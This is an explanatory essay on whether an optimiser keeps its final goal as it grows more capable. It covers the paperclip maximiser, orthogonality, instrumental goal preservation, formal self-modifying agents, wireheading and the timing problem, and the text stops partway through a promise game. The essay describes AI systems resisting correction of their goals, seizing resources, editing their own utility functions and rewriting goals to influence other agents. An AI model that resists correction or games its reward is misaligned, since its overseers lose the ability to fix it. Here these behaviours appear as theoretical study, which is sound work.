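# Does an optimiser keep its purpose as it becomes more capable?

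## What would it mean for an optimiser's purpose to survive?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can, and which becomes far more capable than the people who built it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the example into the academic literature. Writers mostly use it to argue that a very intelligent machine need not share human values. The story also assumes that the machine keeps its original goal through all its learning and self-improvement, but this assumption attracts less attention.

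Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake in designing its goals, and its top goal turns out to be making paperclips. Without malfunctioning, it converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom added that such a machine would resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter its goal.

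The example returns in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, it appears as a case of "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns most of the available resources into equipment for reaching its goal, at human expense. A modest target does not obviously prevent this, because an agent that has to make only ten paperclips can always do a little more to become surer that there are ten, even after it has apparently made them.

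A goal that survives every upgrade is a disaster if the goal is to make paperclips, but a safeguard if it is to promote human welfare. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom uses the same reasoning about lasting goals to conclude that a machine with a friendly top goal would stay friendly.

### Goals, rules and measures

The terms are easier to define for a smaller machine. Suppose a computer runs a paperclip factory and has learned from experience that more wire means more paperclips.

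The computer is an optimiser: a system that selects actions or designs because they score well by some standard. A utility function expresses the standard as a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use the simplest one available, in which utility rises with the total number of paperclips in existence and nothing else affects it. Since the factory computer cannot be certain what its actions will bring about, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

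EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U is the utility function. Suppose an order of wire has a 90 per cent chance of arriving and would yield 10,000 extra paperclips if it arrives, while mending a jammed press would certainly yield 9,500. The order's expected yield is 9,000 paperclips, so the computer mends the press.

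In the formula, P represents the machine's beliefs and U represents its purpose. Learning is usually taken to change P and leave U alone, but this is only a convention. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the philosopher Olav Vassend's observation that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities while holding its probabilities fixed. Many systems also have no identifiable U. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, distinguishes a utility function that programmers write into a machine from one that merely summarises the preferences of an agent built another way, such as a neural network or a human being. An engineer could check whether a written function had changed, but a summarising function doesn't exist apart from the behaviour it summarises.

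A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because that helps to achieve something else. For the factory computer, paperclips are the final goal. Wire can enter its workings in several ways:

- The computer works out that more wire would raise output, and so sets about getting some. Wire is then an instrumental goal. If the presses are already running flat out, the sum comes out differently and the ordering stops.
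- The computer orders wire whenever it can, without doing the sum. It is following a heuristic, a rule or habit that usually serves a goal and that the agent follows without checking the goal each time. When the presses are at capacity, wire piles up in the yard.
- The factory's owners find it slow to count paperclips, so they judge production by the weight of wire the factory uses. Wire is now a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure.

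A machine can drop a heuristic or an instrumental goal and keep its purpose. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) explicitly limits the argument for lasting goals to final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. A factory computer that stops buying wire because it discovers the presses are the bottleneck still has the same purpose and is pursuing it more effectively.

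If a computer keeps hoarding wire when no paperclips come of it, it may be following an old habit, or wire may have been its goal all along. Armstrong's informal test is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. We could apply this by giving the computer a warehouse of finished paperclips, a furnace and a machine for drawing wire. If it melts the paperclips down to get wire, paperclips are not its final goal. If it only keeps sending off its usual orders, habit is the better explanation.

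*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines intelligence as knowledge, heuristics and reasoning, and values as the criteria that determine which goals are worth pursuing. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between the two. In evolved creatures, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence already has values built into it. That is a fair point about animals, but how far it applies to machines depends on how people build them. The argument also bears more on how likely a paperclip maximiser is than on whether one could exist.

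### Could have the goal, would keep the goal

The orthogonality thesis is the claim most closely tied to the paperclip maximiser. In Bostrom's 2012 wording, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that a mind could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The definition doesn't include good sense about what to aim at, so a brilliant paperclip maker is not a contradiction in terms.

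The "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. Bostrom also grants that a mind can be possible but hard to build.

This claim concerns which combinations of mind and goal could exist, and leaves open how any of those minds will develop. Armstrong, defending a narrower version, does not argue that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense" and takes the thesis to be about possible states. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that the thesis is strictly compatible with the view that superintelligent machines would very probably turn out moral.

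Goal preservation is the claim that an agent keeps its final goal as it learns and improves. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and defends it by arguing that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goal.

Neither orthogonality nor goal preservation implies the other. Suppose there are three possible goals (paperclips, staples and thumbtacks), and every mind moves to the next goal in the list each time it becomes more intelligent, returning to paperclips after thumbtacks. If different minds start with different goals, some mind pursues each goal at every level of intelligence, so orthogonality holds even though no mind keeps its goal through an upgrade. Now suppose that every mind, however intelligent, always pursues knowledge. Every mind then keeps its goal as it becomes more intelligent, but orthogonality is false because no mind pursues any other goal.

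Even careful writers can confuse orthogonality, a claim about which minds are possible, with the claim that an optimiser will keep its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) correctly lists goal preservation among the instrumental goals. Yet under the heading of orthogonality it also predicts that an artificial general intelligence will use its intelligence to achieve its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless". A claim about possible minds cannot support this prediction about what a mind will do on reflection. Müller and Cannon say it is crucial for orthogonality that a system's objectives "remain stable" however intelligent it becomes, but Bostrom's wording does not require this.

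Miller and colleagues describe machines that rewrite their own goals to win the trust of other agents, and they present these as violations of the orthogonality thesis. They acknowledge that the same cases could instead count against goal preservation, which seems the better classification. If one machine bargains away its paperclip goal, that does not show that such a goal is impossible for an equally intelligent machine.

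Some people use "orthogonality" for a stronger claim than others do. The Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that some possible agent design optimises for paperclips. The strong form is that such an agent faces no difficulty beyond working out how to get paperclips. The entry adds that it would contradict the thesis if the agent had special trouble ensuring that it kept pursuing paperclips, or working out what kind of successor would pursue them. The strong form therefore includes much of the claim that an agent can preserve its goal, and evidence for the weak form does not carry over to it. A forum essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, grants that strange minds are possible but denies that a reflective, self-improving intelligence would keep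 a goal as narrow as making paperclips.

A related mistake is to read the orthogonality thesis, a claim about what is possible, as a claim about what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, polled readers on what the thesis implies. Fourteen of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. Under a different wording, 10 of 13 picked answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording plainly mattered, but the results suggest that the name misleads people. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the thesis more carefully, as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

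### Whose purpose?

"The machine's purpose" is ambiguous. The factory's designers wanted paperclips that customers would buy. They could not reward that directly, so during training they scored the computer by the number of objects that passed a scanner at the end of the line. The trained computer may pursue something different from both. If extra wire always went with a higher score, it could have learned to pursue wire.

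The designers' intention and the training signal can differ because intentions are hard to write down. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a programmer who must find a utility function that matches a human value such as happiness. Armstrong notes that programmers may install a goal exactly and only later realise that it was not the one they wanted. Making the machine more intelligent does not solve this problem. Suppose its goal is to make people smile, and it finds that it can do so by working directly on their facial muscles. *Superintelligence 12* summarises Bostrom's reply that the machine may know its designers meant happiness, but its goal is still to make people smile.

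The training signal and the agent's own goal can differ too. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has said that the paperclip story was meant to show people giving a machine one goal while its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to people. When this happens in a trained system, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation. In new situations, the system competently pursues something other than what its designers trained it for. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) stresses that such a system neither acts at random nor fails entirely. The wire-seeking computer, for example, would be very good at negotiating with suppliers.

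Dung treats the training signal and the agent's goal as much closer than this. Most current systems undergo reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores behaviour and training strengthens whatever scores well. Dung suggests that the reward function determines such a system's final goal, at least in the thin sense of "goal" that merely describes patterns in behaviour. The factory computer's behaviour would fit this claim as long as wire and score rise together. Once they stop doing so, the machine may not behave as its reward function would lead us to expect, so it is safer to keep separate names for the reward function and the goal.

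Goal preservation concerns only the goal the agent itself pursues. A computer that pursues wire from its first day through a thousand upgrades has preserved its goal perfectly, even though it never had the purpose its designers intended.

### Ways to lose a purpose

A purpose could fail to survive in at least six ways.

- The agent abandons it. A machine might trade its goal away in a bargain, as in the cases that Miller and colleagues describe.
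- The agent reinterprets it. Bostrom mentions that an agent may have to carry its goal over from an old ontology, the set of objects and properties in terms of which it describes the world, into a new one. A computer that comes to describe the factory as particles and fields has to settle which arrangements of them count as paperclips.
- The agent judges it worthless. *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) contrasts the engineer's notion of autonomy, which assumes a fixed goal, with the philosopher's, which includes the capacity to decide for oneself what one's goal will be.
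- A measure takes its place. The factory computer might learn to trip the scanner without making anything. When an agent raises its own success signal directly, instead of achieving what the signal was meant to track, researchers call it wireheading.
- It goes missing in a successor. The computer designs a better computer to run the factory, and the new one pursues something slightly different, though the old one never chose the change.
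- It was never there. Observers may have read a goal into a bundle of habits. Dung cites a claim that systems trained purely by supervised learning, which means learning to reproduce the right answers in a set of examples, cannot have goals at all.

The same event can fall under more than one of these. Miller and colleagues hold that a wireheading machine's goal was a high reading on the counter from the start, so people were mistaken about the goal and the machine never swapped it for a measure. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, similarly holds that a machine that gives up paperclips for a worthier aim was never a paperclip maximiser, only a machine that made paperclips until something worthier came along. Either diagnosis may be right in a given case, but applying them to every case would make goal preservation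 true by definition, since no agent could ever lose a goal that it really had. Finding out whether a purpose survived an upgrade therefore requires establishing what it was beforehand, by something like the furnace test, and repeating the test afterwards.

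## Would a rational agent keep the goal it has?

An agent that can rewrite its own code could give itself a different goal. The usual argument that it wouldn't comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. Bostrom, who took up the argument in 2012, avoids the word because it suggests an urge. Most people with an income have reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file one.

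### Judging a change by the present goal

The argument has five steps.

1. Rewriting a goal is an action with consequences, so an agent can compare it with other actions, such as ordering wire or mending a press.
2. The agent makes the comparison with its present utility function, since that is the one it has when it chooses.
3. If it changes its goal, its future self will work towards the new one.
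4. A future self that works towards something else will usually achieve less of what the agent wants now.
5. The change therefore usually scores worse than leaving the goal alone.

These steps do not require the agent to be fond of its goal or to value consistency. A paperclip maximiser would protect its goal for the same reason it would protect its presses, because both help produce paperclips.

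In a common illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some if he took the pill. Telling him that he would feel content about the murders afterwards wouldn't change his mind, because he is deciding by what he wants before he takes it.

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's own site, has a milder example. A robot wants only to play chess, and someone tries to change its utility function so that it values checkers too. The robot resists because it would then spend some time on checkers and play less chess.

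Bostrom considers keeping a goal "even more fundamental than survival" as an instrumental aim. A program that can copy itself exactly loses little when one copy disappears, as long as something keeps pursuing the goal. If programs could also swap memories and skills, it might make more sense to tell them apart by their final goals than by their bodies or personalities.

Steps 4 and 5 include the word "usually" because both Omohundro and Bostrom allow for exceptions, for example when other agents would reward an agent for changing its goal. The argument also applies only to goals that concern the future. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible in the next minute has no reason to preserve that goal until tomorrow.

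### Paperclips or cakes

Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day and will run for 10 days. On the first morning, it can change its goal from paperclips to cakes. If it does, it gets 5 extra paperclips that day, then makes no more paperclips and bakes 20 cakes a day for the remaining nine days.

Keep the goal: 10 × 10 = 100 paperclips

Switch: 10 + 5 = 15 paperclips, then 9 × 20 = 180 cakes

Keeping the goal yields 100 paperclips and switching yields 15. The cakes don't count, because the machine compares the options by the goal it has on the first morning, and that goal doesn't include cakes. The machine would switch if the bonus were large enough. With a bonus of 91 paperclips instead of 5, switching would yield 101.

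The answer reverses if the machine judges each day by the goal it will have that day. Switching then yields 195, with 15 from the first day and 180 from the cake days. This sum counts one cake as equal to one paperclip, although neither goal includes an exchange rate. The exact rate matters little here, since even 10 cakes a day would bring the total to 105.

A machine could also judge the change by its present goal but fail to account for how the new goal would alter its behaviour. It would expect to make 15 paperclips on the first day and 10 on each day after that, 105 in all. It would therefore switch, expecting to gain five paperclips, but would lose 85.

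| How the machine judges the future | Keep | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it will stop making paperclips | 100 | 15 |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing this | 100 | 105 |
| By the goal it will have each day | 100 | 195 |

The result in the first row also depends on how far ahead the machine looks. Switching scores higher if the machine counts only the first day's output (15 against 10), but keeping scores higher if it counts the first two days (20 against 15). If it counts all ten days but discounts later ones, it keeps its goal unless each day counts for less than about a third as much as the day before.

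### Three kinds of agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines the three kinds of agent in this table and proves how each behaves. At every step in the model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function rates each moment between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later moments count for less.

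- A hedonistic agent rates each future moment by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent rates the future by its present utility function. It predicts the future as though its present way of choosing actions, which researchers call its policy, would continue whatever it did to itself.
- A realistic agent also rates the future by its present utility function, but it predicts that its modified self will act differently.

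In symbols, the agents try to maximise the following quantities at time t:

Hedonistic: E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ]

Ignorant: E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) ]

Realistic: E\*[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) ]

The sum runs over every time k from t onwards, and hₖ is the history of actions and observations up to k. The function uₜ is the agent's current utility function, and uₖ₊₁ is the one it will have just after time k. E is the average over possible futures if the current policy keeps choosing the actions. E\* is the average if the actions come from whatever policy the agent will actually have by then.

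To show what goes wrong with a hedonistic agent, the paper describes a machine that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility function to 1, whatever happens on the board. Everitt and colleagues proved that no policy scores better, by the hedonistic standard, than one that always makes this change. No moment can score more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 the ceiling is 10, and the machine reaches it with a single command. It then has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, it may care only about surviving to go on enjoying its perfect score. (The paper distinguishes this from wireheading, which leaves the utility function itself unchanged.)

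An ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it modifies itself, so it may do either and consider the choice optimal. The danger is that it could modify itself by accident. A robot might damage its own circuits, for example, because it doesn't realise that they control its next move. In the cake example, the five extra paperclips break the tie, since without them an ignorant machine would value both options at 100.

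Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent is considering a new policy that would choose badly, by the original utility function, after some observation that might come next. Every observation in the model has some chance of occurring, so adopting this policy has a strictly lower expected value than adopting one that would choose well. An optimal agent therefore adopts a policy that chooses well at the next step, where the same reasoning applies again. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent can reach by acting as it does.

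A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but not in ways that make it serve the original goal less well. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, including any that break ties arbitrarily. This is more useful for safety, because a designer needs to know that the agent will keep serving the original goal whichever optimal policy it follows.

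The model makes two simplifying assumptions. First, the environment never responds to a change in what the agent wants, so nobody can reward the agent for adopting a new goal. The five-paperclip bonus is therefore an addition to the model. Second, the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, while a real machine might make mistakes when rewriting itself.

The paper also describes it as "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since they are defined as maximising it. I think the theorems are most informative as a contrast.

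The hedonistic and realistic agents can be equally able to modify themselves and equally good at planning, yet the hedonistic agent erases its goal at the first opportunity and the realistic agent preserves it. They differ only in which utility function they use to evaluate the future.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that abandoning a goal is not irrational, at least in the sense that matters to Omohundro and Bostrom. Someone is instrumentally rational to the extent that "she adopts suitable means to her ends" (*Instrumental Rationality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). Southan, Ward and Semler call this means-rationality.

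Means-rationality is distinct from ends-rationality, which means choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Someone who collects bottle tops shows means-rationality by finding them cheaply and quickly, and ends-rationality by asking whether they are worth collecting.

An ends-rational agent could change its goal, since it might find good reasons to want something else. But the standard argument is meant to cover any intelligent agent, including one that never asks whether its goal is worth having. The argument must therefore rest on means-rationality alone, and Southan and colleagues deny that this is enough to support it.

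One of the paper's cases, slightly simplified, concerns Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. Means-rationality requires her to take the means to the goals she has. She was painting while she had the goal, and she had lost it by the time she stopped, so there seems to be no moment at which she had a goal and failed to act on it. The paper calls this the timing problem.

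Southan and colleagues argue that dropping a goal doesn't break any rule of means-rationality, so we can't infer from an agent's rationality that it will keep the goal it has. They accept that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it can be rational. They don't predict that machines will drop their goals.

### The delay and goal-first objections

The paper answers several objections, including the "delay" objection that an agent can be irrational now because of a failure that comes later. If Marian threw away all her blue paint on the first evening, she would be acting irrationally that evening, even though the wall would not be affected until morning. On this view, throwing away the goal looks like the same mistake.

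Southan and colleagues reply that having a goal differs from other means of achieving it. If Marian wakes up without paint, she still wants a blue wall but can't produce one. If she wakes up without the goal, she wants something else, so the unpainted wall isn't a failure on her part. Abandoning a goal can never make an agent fail at it while she still has it, because the failure always comes after the goal is gone.

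Critics answer that Marian is already irrational when she decides not to press the button, whatever she wants the next day. An agent is means-irrational if she doesn't take a step that she knows is necessary for something she wants. When Marian makes her decision, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses. Her irrationality doesn't depend on whether she achieves her goal, since rain can make a careful painter fail and a careless painter may succeed because a neighbour finishes the job.

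This answer works if Marian's goal is simply that the wall should end up blue. The "goal-first" objection also appeals to what the goal is about rather than who has it at the time. Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. If a failure is any occasion when someone offers her cake and she doesn't eat it, abandoning the goal leads to one failure and keeping it leads to none. So on Monday night her goal gives her a reason to keep it.

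Southan and colleagues reply that Ronya fails by the standard of the goal, but that by Tuesday the goal is no longer hers, and means-rationality concerns only the goals an agent has. They also deny that an agent must protect a final goal merely because it is final. Gandhi may have a further reason to refuse the pill, because he believes that killing is wrong. A person who gives up a cherished aim may also be worse off for it. But an argument about every possible superintelligence cannot rely on the machine having moral beliefs or any well-being to lose.

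Many human wants are conditional on our still having them. Someone who plans to eat lunch tomorrow generally wants lunch only if she is hungry, so she makes no mistake by taking a medicine that happens to remove her appetite. If Ronya's goal on Monday was like this, the timing argument is right about her. Gandhi's wish is different, because he wants people to be safe even if he stops caring about them.

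The paperclip maximiser, as writers usually describe it, is like Gandhi in this respect. The utility function that Miller and colleagues use counts every paperclip, whether or not anyone still wants it. If a machine with that function foresaw the consequences and still gave up its goal for five extra paperclips, it would be choosing an outcome it values at 15 over one it values at 100. The timing problem doesn't justify that choice, but it does show that the standard argument needs a premise about the kind of goal an agent has.

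### Two ways of adding up the future

Critics have also put the disagreement in mathematical form. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, and let Vₜ be the rule by which the agent values states at that time. Let t₀ be the moment of decision. An agent could then try to maximise either of two sums:

Σ Vₜ₀(sₜ)

Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

In the first sum, the agent values every future state by the rule it has when it decides, while in the second it values each state by the rule it will have when that state arrives. The two sums correspond to the first and last rows of the paperclips-and-cakes table, so the first agent keeps its goal and the second switches.

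The critics conclude that the timing argument applies only to agents that don't use the first sum. They add that an agent using the second sum would want to give itself the easiest goal available, as the hedonistic chess machine does, rather than just tolerate a change of goal.

The authors respond that their argument doesn't depend on hedonistic agents. They think it is enough that abandoning a goal leaves no goal unsatisfied, even if it satisfies none. We can make this more precise with a third rule, under which the machine counts only the days when it fails at the goal it has on that day. It never fails whether it keeps its goal and makes paperclips while it wants paperclips, or switches and bakes cakes while it wants cakes. Both choices score zero, so the rule permits either.

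That tie disappears if the presses jam on one day in ten while the ovens always work. Over ten days, the machine can then expect one day of failure if it keeps its goal, but only a tenth of a day if it switches. A machine that tried to minimise its failures would therefore switch, and it would do better still with a goal at which it could never fail. To avoid this result, a defender of the timing argument can treat the third rule only as a test of irrationality, not as something the machine tries to minimise. But then the rule doesn't determine what the machine will do, which depends on some other part of its design.

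### Rational requirement or design?

Whether an agent judges by its present goal therefore depends mainly on how it is built. An agent that uses the second sum has unusual priorities, but it need not have made an error in reasoning. Bostrom discusses a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and so highly intelligent in the sense the orthogonality thesis requires. By that definition, a machine could also be highly intelligent and yet indifferent to whatever happens after it changes its goal.

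If an agent values future states by its present goal, and foresees that changing that goal would make those states worse, it would be irrational to make the change without some compensating gain. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the argument for machine autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI*, states both conditions.

According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, an entity will keep its goal only if it is "purely fixated" on maximising its utility function and intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function. Greater intelligence helps it make that prediction but doesn't make it purely fixated.

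Arguably, the second kind of agent also has a lasting goal, which is to score well by whatever goal it has at the time. It would refuse to become an agent of the first kind, permanently devoted to paperclips, because that would yield 100 instead of 195. In that sense, it preserves the rule that governs its choices. But this offers little reassurance to anyone who cares what the machine makes, since it can switch from paperclips to cakes, and then to a goal that gives it a perfect score whatever happens, without breaking the rule.

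Capable agents might end up with utility functions even if they started without them. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals this way. His argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, according to which an agent whose choices don't fit expected-utility maximisation can be exploited and may predictably lose assets for nothing.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, give several reasons why the theorem doesn't show that an agent will guard its present goal. An agent that others could exploit in theory may, like most people, lose very little in practice. It may also judge it too dangerous to become a strict maximiser, because a strict maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out, and the agent might leave out something it values. Any sequence of decisions also maximises some utility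 function if the function can be complicated enough, so we can't infer that an agent will guard its present goal just because it counts as a maximiser. Armstrong and his colleagues consider it nearly certain that an AI *could* develop the drives Omohundro describes, but think that the claim that it very probably *would* needs further assumptions.

Humans are the only highly intelligent agents we have long experience of, and they don't guard their final goals very closely. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. This person may already have wanted to become someone who cares in that way, in which case the decision serves an existing goal. Bostrom also suggests that people let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. The same might be true of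 a machine, unless it has an explicitly written utility function.

A more promising case for goal preservation starts from what developers are likely to build. People want machines that can carry out long projects, and a machine that may abandon its goal on the second day is of little use for a ten-day job. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer agents that judge future outcomes by their present goals. This argument is plausible, but it depends on facts about developers and their methods, so it can't support a prediction about every possible superintelligence.

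Everitt and colleagues also list three reasons for developers to avoid a perfectly realistic agent. If the original utility function contains a mistake, the agent will resist attempts to correct it. If the designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will want to stop learning, because the later versions are worse by its current function. If they make the agent occasionally try unpromising actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world, it may remove that habit, because each such action lowers its expected utility.

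## Are there goals that a capable agent could not keep?

An agent has reason to protect its current goal only when keeping the goal is the best way to achieve it, as it usually is. But a goal can be about the agent's own mind, and achieving it may then require the agent to give up either the goal or its abilities. Even an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, can be worth giving up if other agents can see it and treat the agent worse because of it.

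### Goals about one's own mind

The best-known case of a self-referential goal, one that mentions the agent itself, is Bostrom's intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid. Such a mind is possible but would not last long, at least if it can rewrite itself. It would lose its intelligence, but it could keep its goal for as long as it was able to want anything. The case therefore limits which goals can stay combined with high intelligence, but it isn't really an exception to goal preservation. How soon the mind should make itself stupid depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants to be stupid for as much of the future as possible, it should first use its intelligence to make sure that nobody repairs it.

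Armstrong doubts that an agent could have become intelligent if it wanted to be much less efficient. He also mentions an indirect version, in which the agent wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. That goal is merely odd, because the agent could keep both the goal and its intelligence by fooling those people.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives a purer example, a machine whose utility is the total future time during which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. The machine does best by overwriting that function with one that always gives zero. If it will run for ten more days, it then scores ten days. If it leaves the function alone, no score is consistent. A score of zero would mean that the stored function had the value zero throughout, which should earn ten days, while any other score would mean that it never had the value zero, which should earn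 nothing. A capable agent could start with this goal but could not both pursue it well and keep it. Omohundro called the example very obscure and doubted that anyone would want to build such a system.

An agent could have other strange goals but never achieve them. One of Armstrong's examples uses a result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic, a true statement that the system cannot prove. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. If we treat minds as proof systems, and the smarter version can prove everything the present agent can, then neither can prove the statement. Becoming smarter doesn't help, because the goal then refers to a still smarter version.

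Contradictory goals are similar, though they needn't mention the agent. In an interview with the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Häggström discussed incoherent goals as a separate problem from self-referential ones. An example from the Alignment Forum is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. An agent that was certain it could not succeed would have no reason to abandon the goal or to protect it, since every action would score the same. If it thought there was even a tiny chance that it had made a mistake, it would have a reason to keep trying.

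Another of the Alignment Forum's examples, "Make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips", comes closest to a goal that nothing could have. An agent that pursues paperclips for their own sake values them, which the goal rules out. If it pursues them for something else, such as beauty, then beauty is its final goal. This problem arises because the goal specifies a motive as well as a result.

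Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined four possible weaknesses in the theory: self-referential contradictions, a challenge from physics, moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. He concluded that the criticisms call for caution about the theory's predictions but are "far from conclusive". That seems right for self-reference, because the goals that cause trouble are peculiar and a designer could avoid them by not mentioning the machine's own mind in the goal.

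A forum essay, *Self Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, argues that the exception is much broader than this. Any machine that acts on the physical world is part of that world, so a powerful one must include itself in its model of the world. The essay concludes that the machine's goals must include keeping that model accurate. But in the formula for expected utility, the machine's model of itself belongs in P, its beliefs, not in U, its purpose. A paperclip maximiser has to know where its own presses and processors are, but its goal is still only about paperclips. One commenter replied that it would seek an accurate model anyway, as an instrumental goal.

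### When storage is expensive

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because a utility function has to exist physically in the machine. One is a utility function that rewards its own replacement. The other two concern the resources needed to store a goal and the goal's effect on other agents.

Suppose part of a paperclip maximiser's utility function is a rule for a situation that has a one in 1,000 chance of arising. If having the rule in that situation would be worth 1,000 paperclips, its expected value is one paperclip. The machine should delete the rule if the memory it occupies could help to produce five paperclips instead. If the chance were one in 100, the rule's expected value would be ten paperclips, and the machine should keep it. This exception does little to weaken the general claim that capable agents keep their goals, because the machine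 deletes only what it expects to need very rarely. Omohundro thought the exception was unlikely to arise.

He found the effect on other agents more interesting, and credited the idea to Carl Shulman. A machine might make itself want revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and let potential attackers see this change. If the attackers believed it was real, they might leave the machine alone.

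### A promise to Alice

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, the published version of the paper on self-rewriting machines discussed earlier, develop Shulman's idea. They give three conditions that probably account for most cases in which a machine would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
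2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition can be met because the machine can't always keep its goal and adopt a new behaviour that would produce more paperclips. The paper describes a game that shows why. Alice moves first and can play Nice or Mean. The machine promises to reward her if she plays Nice.

Suppose playing Nice means lending the machine a press, which costs Alice $10 in wear and lets the machine make 100 extra paperclips. The machine promises her $20 in return, which it could otherwise spend on wire for 30 of those paperclips.

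| Outcome | Machine's extra paperclips | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Mean | 0 | $0 |
| Alice plays Nice and the machine pays | 70 | $10 |
| Alice plays Nice and the machine doesn't pay | 100 | −$10 |

Once Alice has lent the press, a pure paperclip maximiser gets 70 if it pays her and 100 if it doesn't, so it doesn't pay. Alice can predict this, so she plays Mean and the machine gets nothing. A sincere resolution to pay wouldn't help, because the machine would make the same comparison when the money was due.

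Now suppose the machine visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips. Breaking the promise would score 100 − 50 = 50, and keeping it would score 70. The machine will therefore keep its promise, so Alice lends it the press. By the old utility function, which counts only paperclips, the rewrite scores 70 and keeping the old goal scores 0.

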